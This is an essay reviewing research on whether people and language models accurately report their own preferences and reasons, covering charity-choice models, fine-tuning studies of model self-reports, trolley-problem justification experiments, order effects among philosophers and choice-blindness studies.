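Hardly anyone is ashamed of wanting a large kitchen. People may be less candid, even with themselves, about how much they want to help others. Carlson, Yu and Crockett studied this in an early experiment, which they describe in a research poster, *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*. People chose 52 times between money for themselves and money for a charity, with one amount up to six times the other. The researchers used a model with a single weight:

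ΔV = s − αc

Here s is the amount for the chooser, c is the amount for the charity, and α is how much she values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar for herself. She keeps the money when ΔV is positive. If α is 0.5, she will take $10 for herself over $15 for the charity, because 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. She will give up the $10 if the charity would get $30, because 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5. Someone with an α of 1 always chooses the larger amount, whoever gets it.

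Participants reported how much they had wanted each outcome by adjusting the proportions of two coloured bars. They did the same for 52 choices between two kinds of gift card, where nobody's self-image was at stake. The reports agreed closely with the fitted weights, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.90. About half of the participants had also reported their preferences before making any choices, and these reports were similarly accurate. Bem's theory does not explain the accuracy of these early reports, because participants can't have inferred their preferences from choices they had not yet made. They could, however, have drawn on memories of earlier giving. The samples were small, with 67 people reporting afterwards and 30 beforehand. *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, a related study of 71 people, also found that reports tracked the fitted weights, and that participants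 were highly confident in their reports.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson et al., 2023) extended this work to five experiments with 2,191 people. People's reports of their motives again correlated strongly with their revealed preferences, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted people's preferences about helping others and asked them again. The new reports matched the new preferences. If people had been relying on a fixed theory about themselves, such as "I'm a generous person", their reports would not have changed.

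They also found that people whose motives fell short of their own standards, or otherwise departed from them, tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. Reports can be biased in this way and still correlate strongly with people's actual motives. Suppose three people have α values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 but claim 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each overstates their generosity by 0.2, so the correlation is perfect and their ranking is unchanged. A charity could use these reports to decide whom to ask first, but it would overestimate donations if it took them at face value.

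Nora says she values generosity, but she gave in response to only one of twenty requests. That is the kind of gap between motive and standard that goes with distorted reports, so a general finding that people report their motives accurately is weak evidence that someone like her does. The distortion also fits the idea that a speaker can blend the two kinds of account. When someone says how much she wants to give, her view of how much she ought to want it may affect her answer.

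### Language models with random preferences

Researchers can control what a language model has learned far more closely than they can control a person's history. Plunkett and colleagues used this control to rule out some explanations that remain open for people. Other researchers had already shown that models can report broad tendencies they acquired in training, such as a preference for risk. Plunkett and colleagues asked whether models could also report the exact weights behind their choices.

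The researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are much less capable than current ones. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. They drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character. They then fine-tuned (further trained) both models on 50 choices by each character. Each example showed two options and the one the character would take, but not the weights.

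Next they had the fine-tuned models make new choices for every character and estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. Finally, they showed the models further pairs and told them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating their decision. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

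The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. The "new characters" rows come from a later experiment with 100 characters who had not appeared in the training on choices.

| Weights the models reported on | Model | No fine-tuning | After training on choices | After further training on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights from training | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
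| Random weights from training | GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The models' own weights for new characters | GPT-4o | n/a | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The models' own weights for new characters | GPT-4o-mini | n/a | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Random weights matter because a model's training data includes a great deal about what people like. If Macbeth had ordinary tastes, a model could correctly report that he likes high ceilings without knowing anything about its own choices. With random weights, he is just as likely to want low ceilings, so common sense can't predict his preferences. The models might still have kept some ordinary preferences that common sense could have predicted. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, which had not had this training, for their weights. Their answers had almost no correlation with the weights that the trained models were using.

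The models couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices either, because each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, and a model had not yet stated a decision when it reported its weights. The design of the experiment therefore excluded both common beliefs and inference from observed choices, the two explanations that Morris and colleagues had tried to exclude by comparing people with observers.

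Training on accurate reports greatly improved the models' reports. The researchers showed each model the correct weights for 50 characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The models had never seen the weights for the characters in the test, so they must have learned something general about how to turn what they already knew into numbers.

The later experiment tested whether this skill extended to preferences that nobody had instilled. The models chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using what they already assumed about them. Training on accurate reports again raised the correlations, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This matters in practice because most of the preferences that users want to know about did not come from an experimenter's random numbers. But it also makes guessing possible again, since a model's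 assumptions about what Jean Valjean wants are probably close to common sense, and a sensible guess would often be right. The training may have taught the models to guess better, or to express their guesses on the scale more consistently.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. However, the human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figure comes from pooling the attributes of all 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues estimated the relationship across everyone together, people scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The people had no training on correct answers, so the fairer comparison is with the models' scores before training, 0.54 and 0.50.

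Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that accurate reports need not come from introspection. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may, as a side effect, have made it more likely to produce the statement that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report the weight correctly without examining how it chooses. Similarly, a waiter who has learned from experience that a regular customer dislikes onions can bring her the right dish and say what she dislikes without observing his own decision.

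This distinction matters when the choices and the reports could diverge, though arguably it matters little if the reports are reliable. If further training changed how the model chose for Macbeth but not its statement about low ceilings, a model that merely repeated the statement would be wrong, whereas one that consulted its own decision process would detect the change. The reports also concern roles the models were playing, and a model that knows how it chooses for Macbeth may not know its own preferences.

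The experiment also had no equivalent of the human observers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same choices, so either might have reported the other's weights as accurately as its own. By the standard that Morris and colleagues applied to people, the results show accurate self-reports but not privileged access.

### A model as its own best explainer

Li and colleagues made that comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They asked whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. They obtained correct explanations for training by experimenting on the model's internals or its input.

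Their simplest experiment comes closest to everyday self-explanation. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers. Then they removed the hint and checked whether each answer changed. They chose the questions so that about half the answers did. An explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

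Without training, Qwen3-8B was very bad at this. It predicted a change in its answer only 8.6% of the time, and it got the whole explanation right in 8.9% of cases. After training on examples, it got the whole explanation right in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company, reached 58.1% after the same training in explaining Qwen. This 25-point gap corresponds to the advantage that choosers had over observers. The untrained score is just as important for ordinary users, who usually ask for explanations from models without this training. Such a model may report that a hint had no effect when the hint decided the answer.

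As with self-prediction, the trained Qwen may have taken a shortcut. It could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare that with its answer when the hint was there. It would then know that the hint made a difference without having observed how. This may be enough for a listener who wants to know what caused an answer, because an experimenter would also test whether the answer changes without the hint.

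Li and colleagues also tried experiments in which this shortcut is less useful. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model would still answer "France". When explaining itself, Qwen3-8B was fully right in 5.0% of cases before training and 64.0% after. Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1% when explaining Qwen, so the advantage of explaining oneself was only about ten points here. Both trained models still made many mistakes.

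In another experiment, explainer models described what kinds of input, such as the names of cities, activate a particular pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored each description out of 100 for how well it predicted when the pattern would be active. On patterns from ordinary text, which differed from those used in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50 when describing its own patterns. Qwen3-8B scored 21, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 34. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 49.

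That result complicates the idea of privileged access. Having internal activity that resembles the target's seems to help, and a close relative has this too. The larger Llama did much better when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activity into the larger model's format; without it, the score was 13. The human and machine comparisons are not quite alike, because these explainers received the target's internal activity directly and differed in how well they could read it. Melissa, like any human observer, had to rely on what Katherine said and did.

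Self-explanation in this sense is also slightly indirect, because Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy of it to do the explaining. The copy was therefore describing the model it had been before training. They recommend using these explanations alongside experiments on the model, and always checking them against those experiments when the stakes are high.

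## Do stated moral principles produce moral judgments or follow them?

Psychologists can test a stated moral principle by changing one feature of a moral case, seeing whether people's verdicts change, and asking them to explain the difference. Researchers tested a language model's explanation of its answer in a similar way, by removing a hint from the question and seeing whether the answer changed. Someone who reached her verdicts by consciously reasoning from a principle should be able to state it. If she came up with the principle only when asked to justify her verdicts, as Haidt thinks usually happens, it may leave out what led her to them.

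### Principles people follow but cannot state

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles. The action principle is that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than doing so as a foreseen side effect. The contact principle is that harm is worse if it involves touching the victim.

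The researchers wrote pairs of cases that differed in only one of these respects. In four of the cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Frank can save them by pushing a man off a footbridge, so that the boxcar hits him and slows down. Evan can do the same by pulling a lever that drops the man off the bridge, so his case differs from Frank's only in physical contact. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but if he does nothing, the man will fall and the five will be saved. Comparing Jeff with Evan isolates the action principle. Dennis can pull a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in front of it. Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man, but Dennis would save the five even if the man weren't there, so comparing them isolates the intention principle.

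On a website, 332 people rated such cases from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"). The cases formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. In 17 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. The remaining pair differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs each that they had judged as the principles predict. Participants saw the two cases in each pair side by side, with a reminder of which they had found more permissible, and had to justify the difference.

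A justification counted as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference that could explain the person's ratings and treated it as the basis for them. Any such difference qualified, but 95% of the sufficient justifications relied on the principle under test. The table covers 526 justifications, some of which appear in more than one row.

| What the justification did | Action | Intention | Contact |
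|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could state the action principle, so they had the knowledge needed to reason from it. But they may have worked it out only when asked, since anyone comparing Evan with Jeff can see that only one of them acts. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

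People had much more trouble with the intention principle. Their ratings followed it, but fewer than a third of their justifications could account for those ratings. Intention and contact each changed the average rating by about half a point, yet people explained the contact pairs nearly twice as often, so the size of the effect does not explain the difficulty. If asked for their moral principles, these participants would probably have left out a distinction that affected their verdicts.

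Some people said that they had clicked the wrong button, or had assumed that the victim would survive when the story said otherwise. A few may really have made these mistakes, but honest mistakes should be equally common for every principle. People gave these explanations for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged, compared with 5% of the action pairs, so Cushman and colleagues conclude that some of the explanations were confabulations. If 5% is the rate of honest mistakes, though, more than half of the explanations for intention and contact pairs could be honest.

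### Naming a cause and rejecting it

Many people recognized that physical contact had influenced their judgments but would not defend its influence. One participant admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this view was "hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues doubt that these people had consciously reasoned from a principle about contact, because they would have had no reason to disown it so soon afterwards. More probably, the thought of pushing someone affected their judgments directly. They noticed the role of contact only when they compared the two cases, and then decided that it should not matter. The researchers suggest that contact may be easier to notice than intention, which would explain why people did not work out the intention principle in the same way, but this is speculation.

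Such a participant has correctly described what influenced her judgment but refused to make it a principle. She resembles the shopper in Armstrong's example who learns that a random number affects her offers and then avoids seeing it. If the participant can correct for the influence of contact in future, knowing that she rejects it will help a listener predict her verdicts. If pushing still seems worse to her, the listener will predict them better by assuming that contact continues to influence her.

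These results also refine what we can conclude from Haidt's evidence. People who cannot say why it is wrong for a brother and sister to sleep together may still know they are applying the principle that siblings should not do this. Cushman and colleagues point out that being unable to justify a principle is different from not knowing what distinguishes the cases one condemns from the cases one allows. Someone could state the action principle correctly, and so identify what led to her judgment, but be unable to say why a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission.

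### Different reasons for different cases

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) studied the intention principle in a larger group of about 5,000 website visitors. In one case, Denise can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, Frank can shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train. Among people who saw the case in question first, 89% thought Denise's act was permissible and 11% thought Frank's was.

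The researchers coded 330 usable justifications from people who approved of Denise turning the train and condemned Frank for shoving the man. Only 30% correctly gave a factual difference between the cases as the reason, even though the researchers accepted any difference. Some of the others said they had a gut feeling. Others defended Denise by saying that five lives matter more than one, and condemned Frank by saying that killing is wrong. Both reasons sound like principles, but a person who followed the first would also approve of Frank, and one who followed the second would also condemn Denise. A listener who heard only one of these explanations would wrongly predict the speaker's judgment of the other case.

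People who had read moral philosophy gave a sufficient justification in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for everyone else. But their verdicts were almost the same as other people's, with 91% of them approving of Denise and 11% approving of Frank. This is consistent with education helping people state a principle without changing how they judge. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who choose to read philosophy may already have been better at explaining themselves.

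Frank's case differs from Denise's in several ways, so the researchers also wrote a pair of cases that were more alike. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy object and slow down. In Ned's case the object is a man, while in Oscar's a man happens to be standing in front of it. Among people who saw these cases first, 56% approved of Ned's act and 72% approved of Oscar's. But when the same people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers, presumably because the cases looked so similar.

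To find more people who distinguished the two cases, Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had seen only one case and asked them about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 allowed Oscar's act but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of their justifications, mostly to exclude people who had added assumptions to the story. Only three of the remaining 23 were sufficient. This agrees with the 2006 result but adds little to it, because the sample is tiny and people whose opinions had changed over the 20 weeks could have given the same pair of answers without following any principle that they could report.

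### Philosophers and the order of cases

Most people in these studies had no training in moral philosophy. Professional philosophers may have thought about such cases for years, so they seem more likely to judge by principles they already hold. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order in which philosophers and other people read pairs of cases. Order should make no difference to someone applying a settled principle.

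Their best-known pair resembles the choices facing Denise and Frank. In the switch case, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person. In the push case, someone saves the five by pushing a person in front of it. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 54% rated the two acts equally, compared with 73% of those who read the push case first. People tend to disapprove of pushing whichever case they read first. If they have just condemned it, they judge the switch more harshly to match, but approving of the switch does not make them much more lenient about pushing. Order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

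Later in the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62% agreed, compared with 46% of those who had read the push case first. It seems that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then endorsed whichever general view fitted those verdicts. About one philosopher in six could account for the difference of 16 percentage points, so most may have held views about double effect that did not depend on the order.

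Order had less consistent effects on other principles. The researchers also used pairs of cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody, and about action and omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one. Order affected philosophers' views on the moral luck principle but not on the action-omission principle. Among non-philosophers, it affected views on the action-omission principle but not on the other two. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore considered the evidence that order affects principles tentative, though they had much firmer evidence that it affects verdicts.

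### Attempts to remove the order effect

In a second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read the switch case. Half also read the push case, and the rest read a drop case, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of the boxcar. The table shows how many people rated the two acts equally.

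| Group | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants comparing switch with push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants comparing switch with drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Order seemed to affect the ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no sign that the effect was smaller among philosophers who already knew these problems, claimed expertise in them, or said they had held a stable opinion before the study. About three-quarters of the philosophers knew the problems, and 40% said their opinion was stable.

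The researchers told half of the participants to reflect on arguments for and against each act, and on how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others. Reflection did change their verdicts: 39% rated the two acts equally, compared with 54% of the others. But order affected them about as much as it affected the others.

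Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so both save 200 on average. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. The effect was similar for non-philosophers, at 83% and 43%.

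One defence of these answers is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that philosophers familiar with the problem should know the numbers are exact. The wording of the first problem also affected people's answers to a second, which this reading does not explain.

### Mixed results on principles

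The second study did not reproduce the earlier effect of case order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first and 62% after reading it second. The first result may still be real, because only 66 philosophers in the second study both did not know of the earlier research and were in conditions close to those of the original study. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

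The cases philosophers had read affected the principles they endorsed. The researchers asked whether harming one person to help several is morally better, worse or the same when the harm is done face to face rather than less directly. After reading the push case, 22% of philosophers said that face-to-face harm was better, compared with 32% after reading the drop case, which involves no contact. Reading the push case presumably made face-to-face harm seem worse.

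The answers to this question also poorly describe how people judged the cases. Participants rated pushing worse than dropping, with averages of 5.3 and 4.5 on a scale where 7 is extremely bad. Yet most philosophers said that harming someone face to face makes no moral difference, and of the rest, more called it better than worse. Each participant read only one of the two cases, so nobody had a chance to notice the mismatch.

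Contact also seems to have influenced what non-philosophers said about double effect. After reading the push case, 60% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% after the drop case, even though the doctrine treats the two cases alike because both use the victim as a means. A likely explanation is that the push case seemed much worse than the switch case, partly because of the contact, and people then endorsed a respectable principle that distinguishes them. They may have mistaken the influence of contact for a concern about using someone as a means, whereas the participant who had felt "fooled" recognised that influence and rejected it. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance.

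### Are these the verdicts philosophers rely on?

Rini (2015) argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that experiments like these do not test what matters most about philosophical expertise. Philosophers might have the same unreliable reactions as everyone else but use them better, by discarding the weak ones before they build a theory. Rawls similarly wanted moral theory to start from "considered judgments", which people make with confidence and attention to the facts, and which remain stable over time. A philosopher who rates a case in under a minute may be reporting a reaction she would not rely on in her work.

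Rini recognises that this defence fails if philosophers cannot tell which of their judgments are stable. The 2015 study suggests that they often cannot, since order affected those who claimed a stable opinion just as much as those who did not. But some may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable, so a better test would ask the same philosophers about judgments they have used in print, in both orders, months apart. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that order would not sway the leading specialists on these problems, though they have no evidence for this.

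According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' verdicts. These findings do not show that people's judgments are unstable in general. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that psychologists once grouped such findings with priming effects, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly change what people think. He no longer accepts the evidence for priming. The experiments on principles also used artificial emergencies, so they cannot show how often people reason from a principle when they decide whether to keep a promise.

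### Fitting principles to verdicts

Even if people usually arrive at principles after their verdicts, this might be a sound way to find good principles. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium depends on this, because it allows verdicts to correct principles and vice versa. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, felt strongly that a bystander may divert a trolley to save five people. Under this method, her conviction counts against any principle that forbids diverting the trolley, but a convincing enough principle could lead her to give up the conviction.

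In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects to using verdicts to justify theories. DiGiovanni imagines a friend who plays a complicated dice game at a casino but can't work out the odds. The friend finds it intuitive that he should play, and concludes that he must be likely to win. He has used his choice to justify the belief that was supposed to justify the choice. According to DiGiovanni, philosophers do something similar when they accept a theory because it gives the answers they already wanted.

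In DiGiovanni's argument, a verdict that one should choose an option is a judgment that the reasons for it are decisive. Only those reasons can therefore justify the verdict, and the feeling that it is right adds nothing to them. DiGiovanni allows that verdicts can help people discover possible reasons, but each reason must then be convincing by itself. One candidate is the principle that one should prefer an option that would certainly have better consequences than another, which seems plausible without appeal to a verdict about any case.

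DiGiovanni applies this to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5,000 that you were going to give to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and turn the universe into a utopia if it lands on seven, and you know for certain that he is telling the truth. If a utopia is worth U and the donation is worth D, paying has the higher expected value whenever

U / 1,000,000,000,000 > D

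Most people feel they should refuse. Some philosophers conclude from this that the value of an outcome must have an upper limit, which would keep U low enough to justify refusing. DiGiovanni thinks this is backwards, and that they should first ask directly whether a utopia could be a trillion times better than saving a life, then decide whether to refuse the stranger.

DiGiovanni compares the usual method to fitting a curve. It resembles the way researchers infer a renter's weights from her choices, since both involve finding a simple rule that reproduces a set of answers. Such a rule may describe the person who gave the answers well, but it becomes a justification only if there is some reason to think the answers were right.

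A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that principles also seem convincing only because of how they strike people, so it is arbitrary to trust those reactions and not reactions to cases. DiGiovanni answers that a verdict inherently implies further reasons behind it, whereas a basic reason need not. This difference is real, but a verdict can still be evidence. An experienced doctor's feeling that a patient is seriously ill is a good reason to order tests, even though the feeling does not make the patient ill.

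### Evidence nobody can yet put into words

DiGiovanni regards this as the main counterargument. A person may reach a strong verdict for good reasons that they cannot yet put into words. If so, they would be unwise to dismiss it just because they have not found a convincing reason for it.

DiGiovanni replies that people have little evidence that their verdicts are reliable in this way. They can learn how well their intuitions point to easily stated reasons, because they often find such reasons soon after noticing a verdict. They rarely get this feedback about reasons that take years to articulate, and DiGiovanni struggles to think of many examples. Musschenga, in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, similarly argues that people cannot determine when to trust their moral intuitions, although he thinks they can improve those intuitions. DiGiovanni would change his mind if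 well-designed studies showed that people's guesses about missing reasons were usually correct.

The intention principle may be one of the examples DiGiovanni was looking for. Hundreds of people judged harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect, and most could not say that they were doing so. Some philosophers have argued that this distinction is morally important. If those philosophers are right, people's verdicts reflected a good reason before they could state it, and anyone who ignored her own verdicts because she couldn't state a reason for them would have missed it.

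But the experiments show only that the distinction affected people's verdicts, not that it matters morally. Contact affected their verdicts too, and some people rejected it as a reason as soon as they recognised its influence. They had no obvious way to tell beforehand which verdicts depended on a factor they would later reject. The order effects also support DiGiovanni's side, because a strong feeling about the switch case may depend partly on which case came before it.

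Order also creates a problem for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher who reads the push case first may condemn both acts and reject double effect. If she had read the switch case first, she might have allowed diverting the boxcar, condemned pushing and accepted the doctrine. Her principles would agree with her verdicts either way, so she cannot use their agreement to decide which position is better. A defender can answer that she should give less weight to her verdict on the switch case because she knows about order effects. That is good advice, but to follow it she would need to test herself in different orders, since her opinion may feel stable to her even when it is not.

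DiGiovanni's method has a related difficulty. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether intuitions about basic reasons are reliable, because they express what a person finds convincing and don't predict anything. But a philosopher who finds double effect convincing after considering one set of cases and unconvincing after another needs to know which reaction to trust. DiGiovanni could reply that her verdicts on the cases influenced her view of the principle, which he wants people to guard against. However, she may not notice this influence, and she can't easily consider a principle about killing without thinking of examples.

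Someone who follows DiGiovanni's advice may also end up with principles that do not describe how she acts. DiGiovanni thinks there are probably good reasons to refuse real muggers, but says that if he found those reasons unconvincing, he might still keep the money and would then have to admit he was being irrational. His stated principle would be an honest account of what he thought he should do, but what he felt like doing would be a better guide to what he would do.

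## Do people and language models defend choices they did not make?

The people who struggled to justify their verdicts about runaway boxcars were explaining verdicts they had given, but researchers at Lund University in Sweden asked people to explain choices they had never made. If people can explain these choices as fluently as their real ones, fluency is poor evidence that a speaker knows why she chose as she did.

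In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had preferred it. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

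People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone. They described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted a swap. The researchers then revealed the trick and let anyone who had felt suspicious pick out the swapped photographs. Counting every sign of detection, people had noticed at most 26% of the swaps, and they did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

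Some of the explanations were certainly invented. One participant chose a blonde woman, received a picture of a dark-haired one, and gave the dark hair as the reason for the choice. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. That participant remembered the smile from the face she had chosen, but didn't notice that it was missing from the picture she was holding. A remark such as "she has a nice face" fits either photograph, so nobody can tell which one it was based on.

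Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, that people usually invent their reasons for real choices too. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

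The similarity is weak support for the radical reading, because an accurate memory and a plausible guess can sound alike. A guess is also more likely to be right after a real choice. Someone who has forgotten why she chose a face can look at the photograph again, notice that she likes the smile and conclude that it attracted her. If her taste hasn't changed, she will often be right. If the experimenter has swapped the photograph, she can arrive in the same way at a reason that could not have been hers.

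### A survey that reversed people's opinions

Few people have settled reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another's. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested the method on moral opinions, which people might be expected to know better. The researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current controversies in Sweden, such as government surveillance of email.

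The questionnaire had two pages attached to a clipboard. A slip of paper with the original statements was lightly glued to the first page, covering another set in which some statements had the opposite meaning. When participants folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back to the first page, they saw their same ratings beside the altered statements. Someone who had put 8 beside a statement against email surveillance would now see that 8 beside a statement in favour of it.

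The experimenter asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings about the scale, the experimenter also restated each answer as a question, asking whether the participant agreed with the statement.

Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed statements on current issues. They usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and most corrected the rating. A few more said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Even if these cases are counted as noticed, participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals. Because the researchers reversed two answers for each person, the share of people who accepted at least one was higher, at 69%.

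Hall and colleagues checked whether people who accepted an altered rating also argued for it, or drifted back to their original view when explaining it. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants also tended to argue as strongly as the altered rating implied, forcefully if their answer had been moved from one extreme to the other and moderately if it was moderate.

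These arguments were invented and did not explain why people had given their original ratings. A woman who opposed surveillance when she filled in the form can't have done so because surveillance catches terrorists. But she may have meant what she said. Most adults have heard arguments on both sides, and she may have found the case for surveillance convincing as she made it. In Moran's terms, she may have been making up her mind again instead of recalling how she did so before. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Current Research* (2021) reports that people do change their preferences based on what they believe they chose earlier. Her explanation could then accurately state what she now thinks, even though it is wrong about why she gave her first answer.

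Weak opinions account for part of the result. The further a rating was from the neutral midpoint, the more likely participants were to notice its reversal. Even so, they missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9. Reversal also changes extreme ratings more (a 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes a 4), so participants may have noticed those reversals more often simply because the changes were larger.

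People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that questionnaires about self-insight did not identify the people who reported their weights accurately. Politically active participants, however, were more likely to notice a reversal if they had rated current issues than if they had rated general principles, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before.

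The survey is a problem for Haidt too. Participants readily defended reversed answers, which fits his view that people usually produce moral arguments after reaching a verdict. But he also holds that the verdict comes from intuition, and Hall and colleagues point out that the reversed answers should then have felt wrong. Perhaps questions about surveillance or foreign wars produce weaker intuitions than the story of the brother and sister did.

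### Why people accept a false record

Some participants may have noticed a mismatch and kept quiet because they were being polite or trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy to object. They set no time limit, told participants that they would not judge or dispute anyone's opinions, and asked several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. In their experience, people who report no mismatch are usually surprised and curious when they hear about the trick, which would be hard to explain if they had already known.

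*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have checked more carefully or been more willing to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some mismatches without reporting them. Counting everyone who doesn't object as unaware therefore overstates how often people miss the mismatch.

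People may also remember their choice but fail to use the memory. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. Each student faced three swaps and explained the choice in the usual way for two of them. For the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked only what had happened, such as which feature the student had looked at first, and never why the student had preferred a face. The student then turned over the photograph.

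Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% after an ordinary explanation. Most of these detections came during later questioning. Students objected on seeing the photograph after 32% of the guided interviews and 10% of the ordinary explanations. The guided interviews should have made detection harder, since students had to remember a face for much longer. The higher detection rate suggests that many people who accept a swap could have recalled their choice if prompted to try.

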